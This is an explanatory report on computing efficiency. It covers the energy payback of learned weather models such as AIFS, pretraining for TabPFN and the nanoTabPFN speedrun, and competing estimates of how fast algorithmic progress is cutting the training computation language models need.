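Colfescu and colleagues found no published measurements of forecast energy for the weather systems they assessed, so this estimate uses running times and chip power ratings. An A100 draws up to about 400 watts, and a server processor of the kind ECMWF uses draws about 225. Alexe and colleagues give a running time of an hour for a 15-day forecast, so a ten-day forecast should take about 40 minutes and use 14.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) on 96 processors. AIFS needs 0.017 kWh. The ratio of about 860 is close to ECMWF's own figure of roughly 1,000.

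Three days on 64 A100s come to about 1,840 kWh, so

*n* = 1,840 / (14.4 − 0.017) ≈ 128

At four forecasts a day, AIFS repays its training in 32 days. The table applies the same sum to three other learned models, with training energy as estimated by Colfescu and colleagues:

| Model | Training | Energy (kWh) | Forecasts to repay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's 2022 model | 5.5 days on 1 A100 | 37 | 3 |
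| AIFS Single 1.1.0 | 3 days on about 64 A100s | 1,840 | 128 |
| GraphCast (DeepMind) | 4 weeks on 32 TPU v4s | 2,900 | about 200 |
| Pangu-Weather (Huawei) | 4 networks, each 16 days on 192 V100s | 62,000 | about 4,300 |

At four forecasts a day, Pangu-Weather would take almost three years to offset the resources used to train it. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the models differ in resolution and accuracy. *Diffusion-LAM* (2025) cites a similar estimate that training FourCastNet, an early learned model, took about as much energy as running one physics-based ensemble of 50 ten-day forecasts.

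The number of forecasts AIFS must make before it saves as much computation as its training used depends heavily on which physics model it is compared with. A physics model with a 31 km grid would have about a twelfth as many columns of cells as the 9 km IFS and could take time steps about 3.4 times as long, so it would need roughly 1/41 of the computation. Against that model, AIFS would need about 5,500 forecasts, or almost four years at four a day. The 9 km IFS is still the fairer comparison for pressure patterns and temperature, because AIFS predicts them better than even that model does. For heavy rain and local detail, AIFS isn't a full substitute for the IFS.

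Ensembles shorten the time needed for energy savings to offset the energy used in training, since running 51 forecasts four times a day produces 204 forecasts daily. Even compared with the coarse physics model, and even if the ensemble version took five times as much energy to train, the savings would offset the training energy in about four and a half months.

The energy figure for the final training run also leaves out failed and exploratory runs. *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* (Dainelli, Mozaffari and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that final runs made up only 10 to 23% of research computation at three AI developers. If the share was 10% for AIFS, the 32 days become about 320. The calculation also ignores the energy used to develop physics-based models.

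Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues (2026), in *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models*, estimate a larger saving: over a year of use, with training counted, the physics-based model consumes between 21 and 1,273 times as much energy as the learned ones. By the figures above, it would use only about 11 times as much as AIFS in the first year at four forecasts a day, so they must have assumed more forecasts, less energy for training or more energy for the physics-based model. A weather centre may also use the saved energy to run larger ensembles, as *Diffusion-LAM* points out, in which case its total energy use may not fall.

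### Faster training for weather models

At four forecasts a day, training accounts for almost 99% of the energy AIFS uses in its first year. Further energy savings would therefore have to come mainly from training, and some weather models use their chips very inefficiently. Dainelli and colleagues cite measurements on H100s of 1% utilization for GraphCast and 37% for Aurora. Aurora's developers pretrained it for two and a half weeks on 32 A100s.

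Much of the waste comes from reading data. Weather records are bulky, and the chips sit idle while files load. When researchers replaced the real data for Pangu-Weather with artificial data that needed no loading, the chips processed ten times as many examples per second. In another case that Dainelli and colleagues describe, each example required about 90 separate file reads. Merging the files reduced this to nine, and the researchers projected that a full training run would take 1.3 hours instead of 54. This projected 42-fold gain requires no new hardware and uses the same data, but the original data layout was unusually poor.

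A developer can also start from a network that someone else has trained. One researcher adapted GraphCast to Canada's weather data in 37 GPU-days, while the original training took almost 900 TPU-days. The adapted model beat the Canadian weather service's operational forecast.

### Forty years of data

None of the training times include the time taken to produce ERA5. ECMWF made it by combining decades of observations with forecasts from a version of its physics model, so the learned model depends on the older method for both its training data and its starting conditions.

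Version 1.1.0 of AIFS predicts large-scale pressure and temperature patterns more accurately than the previous version, mostly because of more training data rather than a better network. It trained on two more years of ERA5 and on seven years of operational data instead of two. When Moldovan and colleagues retrained it without the additional years, its accuracy for these patterns fell almost to that of the previous version.

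The learned model also needs further training when the physics model changes. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded the IFS, which altered the starting conditions. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that the new conditions raised the old AIFS's errors in surface temperature by up to 20%. ECMWF fine-tuned the new AIFS on data from the upgraded IFS and says it introduced the two systems on the same day.

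Fine-tuning takes much less computation than full training. In version 1.1.0, it consisted of 7,900 updates averaging 6.5 forecast steps each. That is about as much arithmetic as 51,000 single-step updates, or a sixth of the total. On that basis, the savings from about 21 forecasts would offset the fine-tuning.

### Predicting from tables without a search

Many businesses and scientists keep their data in tables, with a row for each case and a column for each property. A typical task is to predict one column for new rows, such as whether a customer will repay a loan. The usual methods combine many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. For each new table, an analyst trains such a model with many different settings, tests each version on rows kept out of training, and uses the best.

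TabPFN avoids the search. It is a Transformer pretrained on synthetic tables, which a program generates by making up rules that link the columns. During pretraining, the network is given some rows with their answers and predicts the answers for others. To use it on a real table, the analyst gives it the rows with known answers together with the new ones, and it predicts the missing answers. Its parameters don't change, so this step involves no training.

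In a 2025 article in *Nature*, TabPFN's developers reported that on classification tasks, where the answer is one of a few categories, version 2 took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest conventional methods that had been tuned for four hours. They designed that version for tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. Larger tables are harder to handle because the network compares rows with one another, so doubling the number of rows roughly quadruples that part of the work.

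Pretraining takes much longer than the 2.8 seconds. *nanoTabPFN* (2025) reports that it took two weeks on eight RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, or about 2,700 card-hours. If each table saves four hours of tuning, it takes about 670 tables to save as many hours as pretraining used, though this treats an hour on a graphics card as equal to an hour on the analyst's machine. Pretraining is done once for all users of the published network, so those tables can be spread among them.

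Unlike AIFS, TabPFN doesn't depend on decades of records, since its developers can generate as many synthetic tables as they want. But they first have to design a generator whose tables resemble real ones closely enough.

### The nanoTabPFN speedrun

TabPFN gives quick answers, but this does not shorten its pretraining. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter, 2026) introduces a contest to reduce pretraining time, modelled on the NanoGPT speedrun. The contest uses nanoTabPFN, a small, simplified version of TabPFN, and a single NVIDIA L40S chip.

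The target is the average score of a random forest, a standard decision-tree method, on 38 real classification tasks. The score, called ROC AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a random case from one category above a random case from the other. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The organisers cut each task to at most 1,000 rows and 100 columns. The recorded time excludes evaluating the model and generating the synthetic tables.

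The first three columns below come from Öztürk and colleagues, and the last follows from them:

| Main change | Minutes | Synthetic tables | Milliseconds per table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.32 | 80,576 | 55 |
| Muon | 54.41 | 45,824 | 71 |
| Faster attention, 16-bit arithmetic, larger updates | 10.10 | 13,184 | 46 |
| Faster code for Muon and the network | 9.26 | 13,184 | 42 |
| Weaker contributions from earlier layers | 7.57 | 11,200 | 41 |
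| Simpler normalization, extra "thinking" rows | 3.88 | 9,664 | 24 |
| Averaging of recent parameters | 3.48 | 8,768 | 24 |
| Columns processed in groups | 2.15 | 4,992 | 26 |
| Settings found with an AI-driven search | 0.92 | 3,648 | 15 |

Pretraining became 81 times faster on the same chip, because the network needed 22 times fewer tables and processed each one 3.7 times faster. In the NanoGPT speedrun, faster processing of each token contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The nanoTabPFN baseline left more room for improvement because it ran entirely in 32-bit arithmetic and handled one table at a time. Part of the 3.7-fold speedup also came from changes to the network, which now has five layers instead of six.

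Muon made each table take 29% longer to process but cut the number of tables needed by 43%, so the total time fell. It worked with nearly the same settings as in the NanoGPT speedrun, which is some evidence that it helps beyond language and images. Öztürk and colleagues credit most of the improvement in their record to thinking rows, which are learned rows that the network adds to every table. But the number of tables fell by only 14% in that record, so most of the gain came from processing each table faster.

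A random forest's score is a modest target, and a method that reaches it quickly might stop improving soon after. To check this, Öztürk and colleagues let the fastest version train for 71 minutes, about as long as the baseline. It scored about 0.82, compared with 0.807 for the baseline. TabPFN 2.5, a much larger model, scored 0.829 when run without its usual preprocessing and averaging. The faster methods therefore also gave a better model than the baseline for about the same training time.

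The contest has weaker safeguards against luck than the NanoGPT speedrun. The organisers rerun each entry several times and take the median time, but they start every run from the same random seed, so a method could benefit from one favourable starting point. Contestants also tune their settings on the same 38 tasks that define the target, so some of the 81-fold gain may be specific to those tasks.

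## Estimates drawn from hundreds of language models

The NanoGPT and nanoTabPFN contests each measure progress on one small model. To estimate a rate for language models in general, researchers have mostly used published results for models from different years to work out how fast the training computation needed for a given result has fallen. The main estimates range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of about 60 per year. They differ partly because the data are poor and partly because they don't all measure the same thing.

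### A scaling law with time added

Most later work starts from the halving time of about 8 months that Ho and colleagues published in 2024. They gathered results for over 400 language models, 25 of which they tested themselves. For 231 of these, dating from 2012 to 2023, they had all the data the calculation needed: model size, amount of training text, date, and loss on a standard text. The standard texts were two collections of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection.

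Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training text:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants fitted to data. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text.

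Ho and colleagues then replaced *N* and *D* with effective amounts that grow exponentially over time:

effective parameters = *N* × e^(*n* × *t*)

effective data = *D* × e^(*d* × *t*)

where *t* is the number of years since a reference date. Two models with the same size and the same amount of text therefore have different predicted losses if they come from different years. The later one does better, as if it were larger and had more text.

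The growth rate *d* comes from comparing how much the data term shrinks in a year when *D* stays the same with how much it shrinks when *D* grows. Suppose β is 0.04, close to the estimated value. Doubling the text then shrinks the data term by less than 3%. If better methods shrink it by 3.5% a year, a year of progress has the same effect as using about 2.4 times as much text.

The rate for parameters is calculated the same way. Since training computation is about 6 × *N* × *D*, the yearly factors for parameters and data multiply. For example, if effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, the yearly factors are 1.41 and 2, and their product is 2.83, which corresponds to a halving time of 8 months. Small changes to the fit can shift most of the estimated gain from data to parameters, according to Epoch AI, but the total is more stable.

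Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Combining the ten best versions gave 7.8 months and a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6. The paper published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, still gives about 8 months, but with a 90% interval from 2 to 22 months, which is equivalent to a yearly improvement of between 1.5 and 64 times.

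Ho and colleagues extrapolated a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Over those nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months would give a gain of only about 190-fold, and one of 4.5 months would give 17 million-fold. They did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. Training computation grew about a million-fold over the same period, and Epoch AI attributes 60 to 95% of the improvement in language models to growth in computation and data.

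### When data and methods go together

In the equation, all developers in a given year have the same methods, though in reality some clearly have better ones. Whitfill (2025) showed in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* how this could distort the estimated rate.

Developers with the largest datasets may also have the best methods, perhaps because both take money and skilled engineers. If so, their models do well for both reasons, but the fit attributes the whole gain to the data. The estimate of β is then too high, so a year of better methods looks equivalent to only a little extra text, and the estimated rate of progress is too low.

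The opposite can also happen. A developer with much better methods may already have the leading model after training on a modest dataset, and so have no reason to collect more text, while rivals with worse methods need far more to keep up. Extra text then appears to help less than it does, so the estimate of β is too low and the estimated rate is too high.

Whitfill simulated both cases, using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data and a true rate of 45% a year. The fit gave only 16.5% a year when better methods went with larger datasets, at a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

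Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. In experiments that vary the amount of text while keeping the methods fixed, β is about 0.37, roughly nine times the 0.04 that Ho and colleagues found. Shrinking the data term by 3.5% a year would then be equivalent to having only 10% more text each year, instead of 2.4 times as much. If the whole growth rate were nine times too high, the true halving time would be about six years.

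Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. The gap may also arise because their preferred equation leaves out *E*, the irreducible loss. If adding text can remove only a ninth of what that equation treats as the data term, a true β of 0.37 would look like 0.04. But the yearly effect of better methods would also look nine times smaller, so its ratio to β, which sets the rate, would hardly change.

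Anson Ho, the lead researcher, nevertheless described the objection as potentially devastating in his 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI. Whitfill argues that it applies to almost every estimate based on published models, because developers choose how much computation to use after seeing how well their methods work. He suggests experiments in which researchers themselves choose the methods or the amount of computation.

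### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Loss on Wikipedia text is also a poor guide to whether a model can write programs or solve mathematics problems. Benchmarks test those skills more directly, but each covers a narrow range of difficulty, so weak models all score near zero, and within a few years the best models all score near the maximum.

To get a longer record, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then chose the values that best reproduced 1,324 published and in-house scores:

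*score* = *σ*(*slope* × (*capability* − *difficulty*))

Here *σ* is the same S-shaped function as in the vision estimate. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. WinoGrande, a test of which word a pronoun refers to, sets the scale, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, so its predicted WinoGrande score is 83%. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and a predicted score of 93%.

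They then related capability to training computation:

*capability* = *k* × ln(*computation*) + *b*

The constant *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* represents the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of *k* comes from families of models that a developer had trained at different sizes with the same recipe, to keep *b* constant. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta and with four models each. The average *k* was 0.168.

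Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Raising capability by the same amount through computation alone would require increasing the natural logarithm of computation by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, which means using about 6 times as much. The most capable models improved by 0.55 a year overall, so by this estimate better methods and data account for a little over half of the improvement.

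The factor of 6 depends heavily on the choice of family:

| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 | 2–10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 1–10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 | 7–50 |

The weakness is much the same as with β. When extra computation appears to help only a little, the fit attributes more of the improvement to better methods. Ho and colleagues could not explain why *k* was so low for LLaMA 3.1. They trusted that family less but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their overall range is 1 to 50 times a year. They also had to assume that the *k* from twelve Meta models holds for every developer and at every scale.

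The answer changes to about 9 times a year, with estimates from 3 to 40, if the calculation follows the models with the highest *b* instead of the most capable ones. A model can have a high *b* without being among the most capable if its developer used good methods but little computation.

### Catching up with an earlier model

A simpler approach is to track the least computation that any developer has needed to reach a fixed benchmark score, which doesn't require estimating *k*. Aaron Scher used this approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in December 2025. He took training computation figures from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

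Of the 22 models in the data that score at least 40 on the index, six used less training computation than any earlier model that had reached 40. Scher fitted a straight line through these six, with computation on a logarithmic scale. The line falls by 1.217 powers of ten a year, so the computation needed to reach 40 falls by a factor of 10^1.217, or 16.5, each year.

The first of the six models dates from 20 January 2025 and the last from 10 September, 233 days later. The line falls about sixfold over that period. The yearly figure assumes that the pace would have continued for another four months. Scher also repeated the calculation six times, leaving out a different model each time, and the results ranged from 8.5 to nearly 17,000 times a year.

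Here are the results for seven of the levels:

| Index score | Models at or above it | Models on the line | Period | Fall in computation per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 57 | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 11 |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8.6 |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210 |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26 |
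| 40 | 22 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 16.5 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000 |

Scher averaged the slopes, weighting each level by how much he trusted it, and got his headline figure of 60 times a year (57 before rounding). Leaving out only the level at 45 would lower this average to about 25, so the median of 16 is a better summary.

The line for that level starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less computation, by Epoch AI's estimate. xAI had probably used more computation than it needed, since methods did not improve that much in a week.

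A commenter on Scher's post argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both with a reputation for inefficient training, accounted for the whole result. Scher removed both and got a weighted average of 44 and the same median of 16. The commenter accepted that the claim was wrong, but still thought the rate was too high. Developers may have tuned later models more closely to the benchmarks, and some of the test questions may have been in the training text.

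Errors in the estimated computation can also inflate the rate. If an estimate is far too low, the model looks like a new record and pulls the line down. An estimate that is too high usually has no effect, because the model doesn't look like a record. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold a year, before he corrected a couple of wrong entries in the database.

Some of the measured gain comes from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that kept 97% of the larger BERT's performance with about 3% of its training computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train BERT. A developer without a larger model to distill could not have reduced training computation by as much.

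In the Rosetta Stone study, Ho and colleagues therefore excluded the distilled models they could identify. Scher included them, arguing that later developers can usually learn from existing models, so the resulting savings are a real part of catching up. That makes sense for measuring catch-up progress, but it makes his figure even less useful for predicting how fast the leading models will improve.

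Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out about 7.5 months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training computation. At that pace, training computation would fall by a factor of about 40 in a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model, which writes many more tokens before it answers, so part of the computation has moved from training to use. Each token costs about as much as the older model's, so the newer model's answers cost more.

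Scher also used his overall estimate of 20 times a year to make a testable forecast. In September 2025 DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. He predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. The commenter predicted 3 × 10^23, about a thirteenth as much, so the two disagreed more about the method than about the next year. The date has now passed, but there seems to be no published check of either forecast.

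### Ho's estimate for all of training

In February 2026 Ho reviewed this work for Epoch AI and gave his own best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He meant it to cover all training computation, including post-training, which the earlier estimates mostly miss. He did not calculate it from a new dataset, and he suggested that his guess could easily change.

He believes the rate is at least several times a year mainly because quite different methods are all consistent with that. He also compared GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025 and trained with about the same amount of computation. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. He estimated a gain of 2 to 5 times a year from how scores on that test rise with computation.

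Post-training could add to this. Ho cites a separate estimate that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests, though this was one large change rather than a yearly rate.

Ho was also uneasy about the rate of 10 times a year. Over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, it would imply a gain of about a million times, which he finds hard to explain by better algorithms alone.

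### Training a model and running it

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also reports a figure of about 3 times a year, but for the cost of running a model rather than training one. The paper tracks what users paid over time to run a model through a benchmark. For a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or programming, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

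Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips, and some from companies accepting lower profits as competition increases. To remove the effect of competition, the study looked only at open models, which any company can download and offer to customers. It then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 per year.

Running a model can become cheaper without training becoming more efficient. Suppose one developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, and a later developer trains one with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Both runs take 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the two models get the same benchmark score, training has not become more efficient. But the smaller model needs a tenth of the arithmetic for each token it processes, so running it could cost a tenth as much.

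The reverse is also possible. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, was cheaper to train but more expensive to use. Comparing prices per token would hide that extra expense. Scher found that the price per token for a fixed score fell about 82-fold a year in his weighted average, far more than the 5- to 10-fold fall in the price of running a whole benchmark. One reason for the gap is that newer models tend to use more tokens for each answer.

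A factor of 3 a year means halving about every 7.6 months, close to Ho and colleagues' 8 months for training. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes warns against treating the match as confirmation. He accepts the figure for running costs but thinks most of it comes from distillation, in which developers use each new leading model to produce a smaller, cheaper one.

### The latest estimate

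Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, had no newer estimate of the training rate in November 2026. The most recent figure from elsewhere is in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which models how AI systems might speed up AI research. Tadepalli needed the rate at which running costs fall because it determines how many automated researchers a fixed number of chips can support.

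Tadepalli's main source was the work on prices by Gundlach and colleagues, which estimated a rate of 3.2 times a year on a test of graduate-level science questions. Because that estimate rests on a few open models over a short period, he pooled it with three estimates of training efficiency and got about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Pooling makes the figure less dependent on any one dataset, but it combines two rates that can diverge. Tadepalli acknowledges that the training estimates do not measure the quantity he needs, and notes that existing sources differ by an order of magnitude.

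### What each figure measures

| Source | Gain per year | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 (95%); later 1.5–64 (90%) | Pretraining computation for a fixed loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, *Rosetta Stone* | 6 | 1–50 | Training computation for a fixed capability across 38 benchmarks, without distilled models |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 16 (median) to 60 (weighted average) | 2–200 (80%, around the author's own estimate of 20) | Least training computation that reaches an existing benchmark score, 2023–2025, with distilled models |
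| Ho's estimate for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 | 2–50 (80%) | Personal judgement for all training computation, including post-training |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *The Price of Progress* | 3 | – | Cost of running open models at a fixed benchmark score, after removing cheaper hardware |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 | Mainly the cost of running models, pooled with three training estimates |

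## Rebuilding the gains by experiment: from LSTMs to Transformers

Experiments avoid the problem Whitfill raised, because the researchers choose both the method and the amount of computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new kinds of language model on the same text and compared how much computation each needed. They wanted to know whether familiar inventions could explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated for the years up to 2023.

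The current version of the paper accounts for a 3,360-fold gain, but only for runs of about 10^22 FLOP. In small runs, the same inventions give a gain of less than 100-fold.

### Two kinds of network

Long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, were a leading design for language models before the Transformer. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. At each step, learned gates set how much of the list to keep and how much to overwrite. Information from a distant word remains available only if every step in between preserves it.

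A Transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each token. Its attention layers pass information directly between tokens, however far apart they are, and its feed-forward layers then process each token's numbers separately. During training, it can process all the tokens of a passage at once, which suits chips that do thousands of multiplications in parallel. This parallelism reduces wall-clock time but not the FLOP count, so it doesn't appear in Gundlach and colleagues' results.

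### Swapping one part at a time

They started with a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. For each test, they replaced one component with an older equivalent, retuned the size of the updates and trained again. They then compared the FLOP each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached. Models at this loss are very weak. Their uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among about 200 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the NanoGPT speedrun's target.

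| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer | Rescaling them after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside the feed-forward layers | GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
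| Cosine schedule for shrinking the updates | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues then built a "retro" Transformer with the old word-order encoding, feed-forward function, normalization and update schedule all at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The predicted gain over an LSTM was 21.7 times, and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

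Those same refinements account for almost all of the shortfall against the LSTM. The step from the LSTM to the retro Transformer is a factor of about 6 in both cases (21.7 / 3.55 and 7.9 / 1.33).

Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The speedrun's factors do multiply, because contestants timed each record against a program that already contained the earlier changes.

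The size of the shortfall depends on how one measures it. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of several sizes. Comparing individual training runs instead gives 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55, but also lowers the gain over the LSTM to 5.9.

Gundlach and colleagues multiply the measured 7.9 by rough factors from other research for inventions they did not test: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product is about 76, about 290 times too small to explain a gain of 22,000.

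### Training at several sizes

The missing gains might appear only in larger runs. To check, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs.

They subtracted an assumed irreducible loss of 1.9 to get an adjusted loss. For each kind of network, the adjusted loss then fell along a power law, where *C* is the training computation in FLOP:

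Transformer: adjusted loss = 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

LSTM: adjusted loss = 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

The exponents determine how quickly loss falls as computation increases. Ten times as much computation lowers the Transformer's adjusted loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%, so the Transformer's lead widens as runs grow. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an adjusted loss of 3.4 (the unadjusted 5.3 used earlier), and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

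The refinements, by contrast, hardly changed the exponent. It was 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one, and replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent also made little difference. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat these gains as the same at every scale.

### How one invention can look like yearly progress

Suppose a Transformer trains with computation *C*. Setting the two power laws equal gives the computation that an LSTM would need for the same loss, and dividing by *C* gives the Transformer's gain:

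gain = 9.4 × 10^(−6) × *C*^0.388

The exponent 0.388 comes from the two published exponents, as 0.093/0.067 − 1. If those two were equal, the result would be zero and the gain would be constant. The formula is approximate because the published exponents are rounded.

Now imagine that every developer switches to the Transformer in the same year and never changes the method again, while the computation in the largest run grows fourfold each year:

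| Years after the switch | Transformer's computation (FLOP) | LSTM's computation for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 9.1 × 10^19 | 91 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 4.3 × 10^21 | 270 |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10^20 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 780 |
| 6 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 9.4 × 10^24 | 2,300 |

Although nobody has invented anything since the switch, efficiency improves 1.7-fold a year when measured against the LSTM. It doesn't improve when measured against the Transformer of year 0. Gundlach and colleagues get a similar result for a series of modern mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers.

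A developer who has to keep the same chips and training time stays in the first row of the table, gaining a factor of 91 once and nothing afterwards. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 post from the research organisation Forethought, makes the corresponding calculation with totals from an earlier version of the paper. Between 2017 and 2025, the gain was 21,400-fold if computation grew as it actually did, but 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. The halving time lengthens from about 7 months to about 13, and the switch to the Transformer still accounts for most of the smaller gain.

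### Balancing model size and text

The other large scale-dependent gain came from a better rule for dividing a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in computation to train a larger model. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in 2022, finding that model size and text should grow at roughly the same rate. The new rule is named after Chinchilla, the model they used to demonstrate it.

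Gundlach and colleagues did not test the two rules by training models. They put both into Hoffmann's scaling law for a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, which has the same form as the one Ho and colleagues later extended:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the computation budget for 2023. According to Epoch AI, the paper takes its budgets from a trend line through Epoch AI's database of notable models, so the largest runs of the year used far more. For a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the formulas give:

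| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Kaplan's rule makes the model so large that there is only enough computation to train it on less than one token per parameter. Most of its avoidable loss then comes from having too little training text. A developer following the Chinchilla rule could reach the same loss with 3.7 times less computation.

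By these formulas, the two rules are about equally good at 10^19 FLOP, but the Chinchilla rule saves a factor of roughly 46 at 10^25 FLOP. This may be why the mistake lasted until 2022. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that it made little difference until training runs became very large, and that finding it took many expensive runs.

### The total for 2023

Extending the power laws to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues split the gain since 2012 into three factors:

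352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360 (before rounding the factors)

The factor of 352 comes from switching from an LSTM to a Transformer balanced by Kaplan's rule, and the factor of 3.7 comes from the Chinchilla correction. The factor of 2.6 covers all the changes treated as independent of scale, apparently the factor of 1.33 for refinements and the assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%.

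A 3,360-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.1-fold a year, while Ho and colleagues' halving time of 8 months is equivalent to 2.8-fold a year. The 3,360-fold gain leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

Several accounts quote larger totals from earlier versions. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 ICML conference still gives 6,930 for the same period, so revised measurements have roughly halved the total. Epoch AI quotes over 20,000, partly because that figure is for a run of 10^23 FLOP. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary from MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the paper, attributes 91% of the gain to the two scale-dependent changes at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the budget it uses for 2025.

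### Extending the line by five orders of magnitude

The largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP, assuming six FLOP per parameter per token. The 2023 total relies on extrapolating the LSTM power law to runs more than 100,000 times larger. Even the 29-fold advantage may require some extrapolation, since by the fitted formula an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach an adjusted loss of 2.5.

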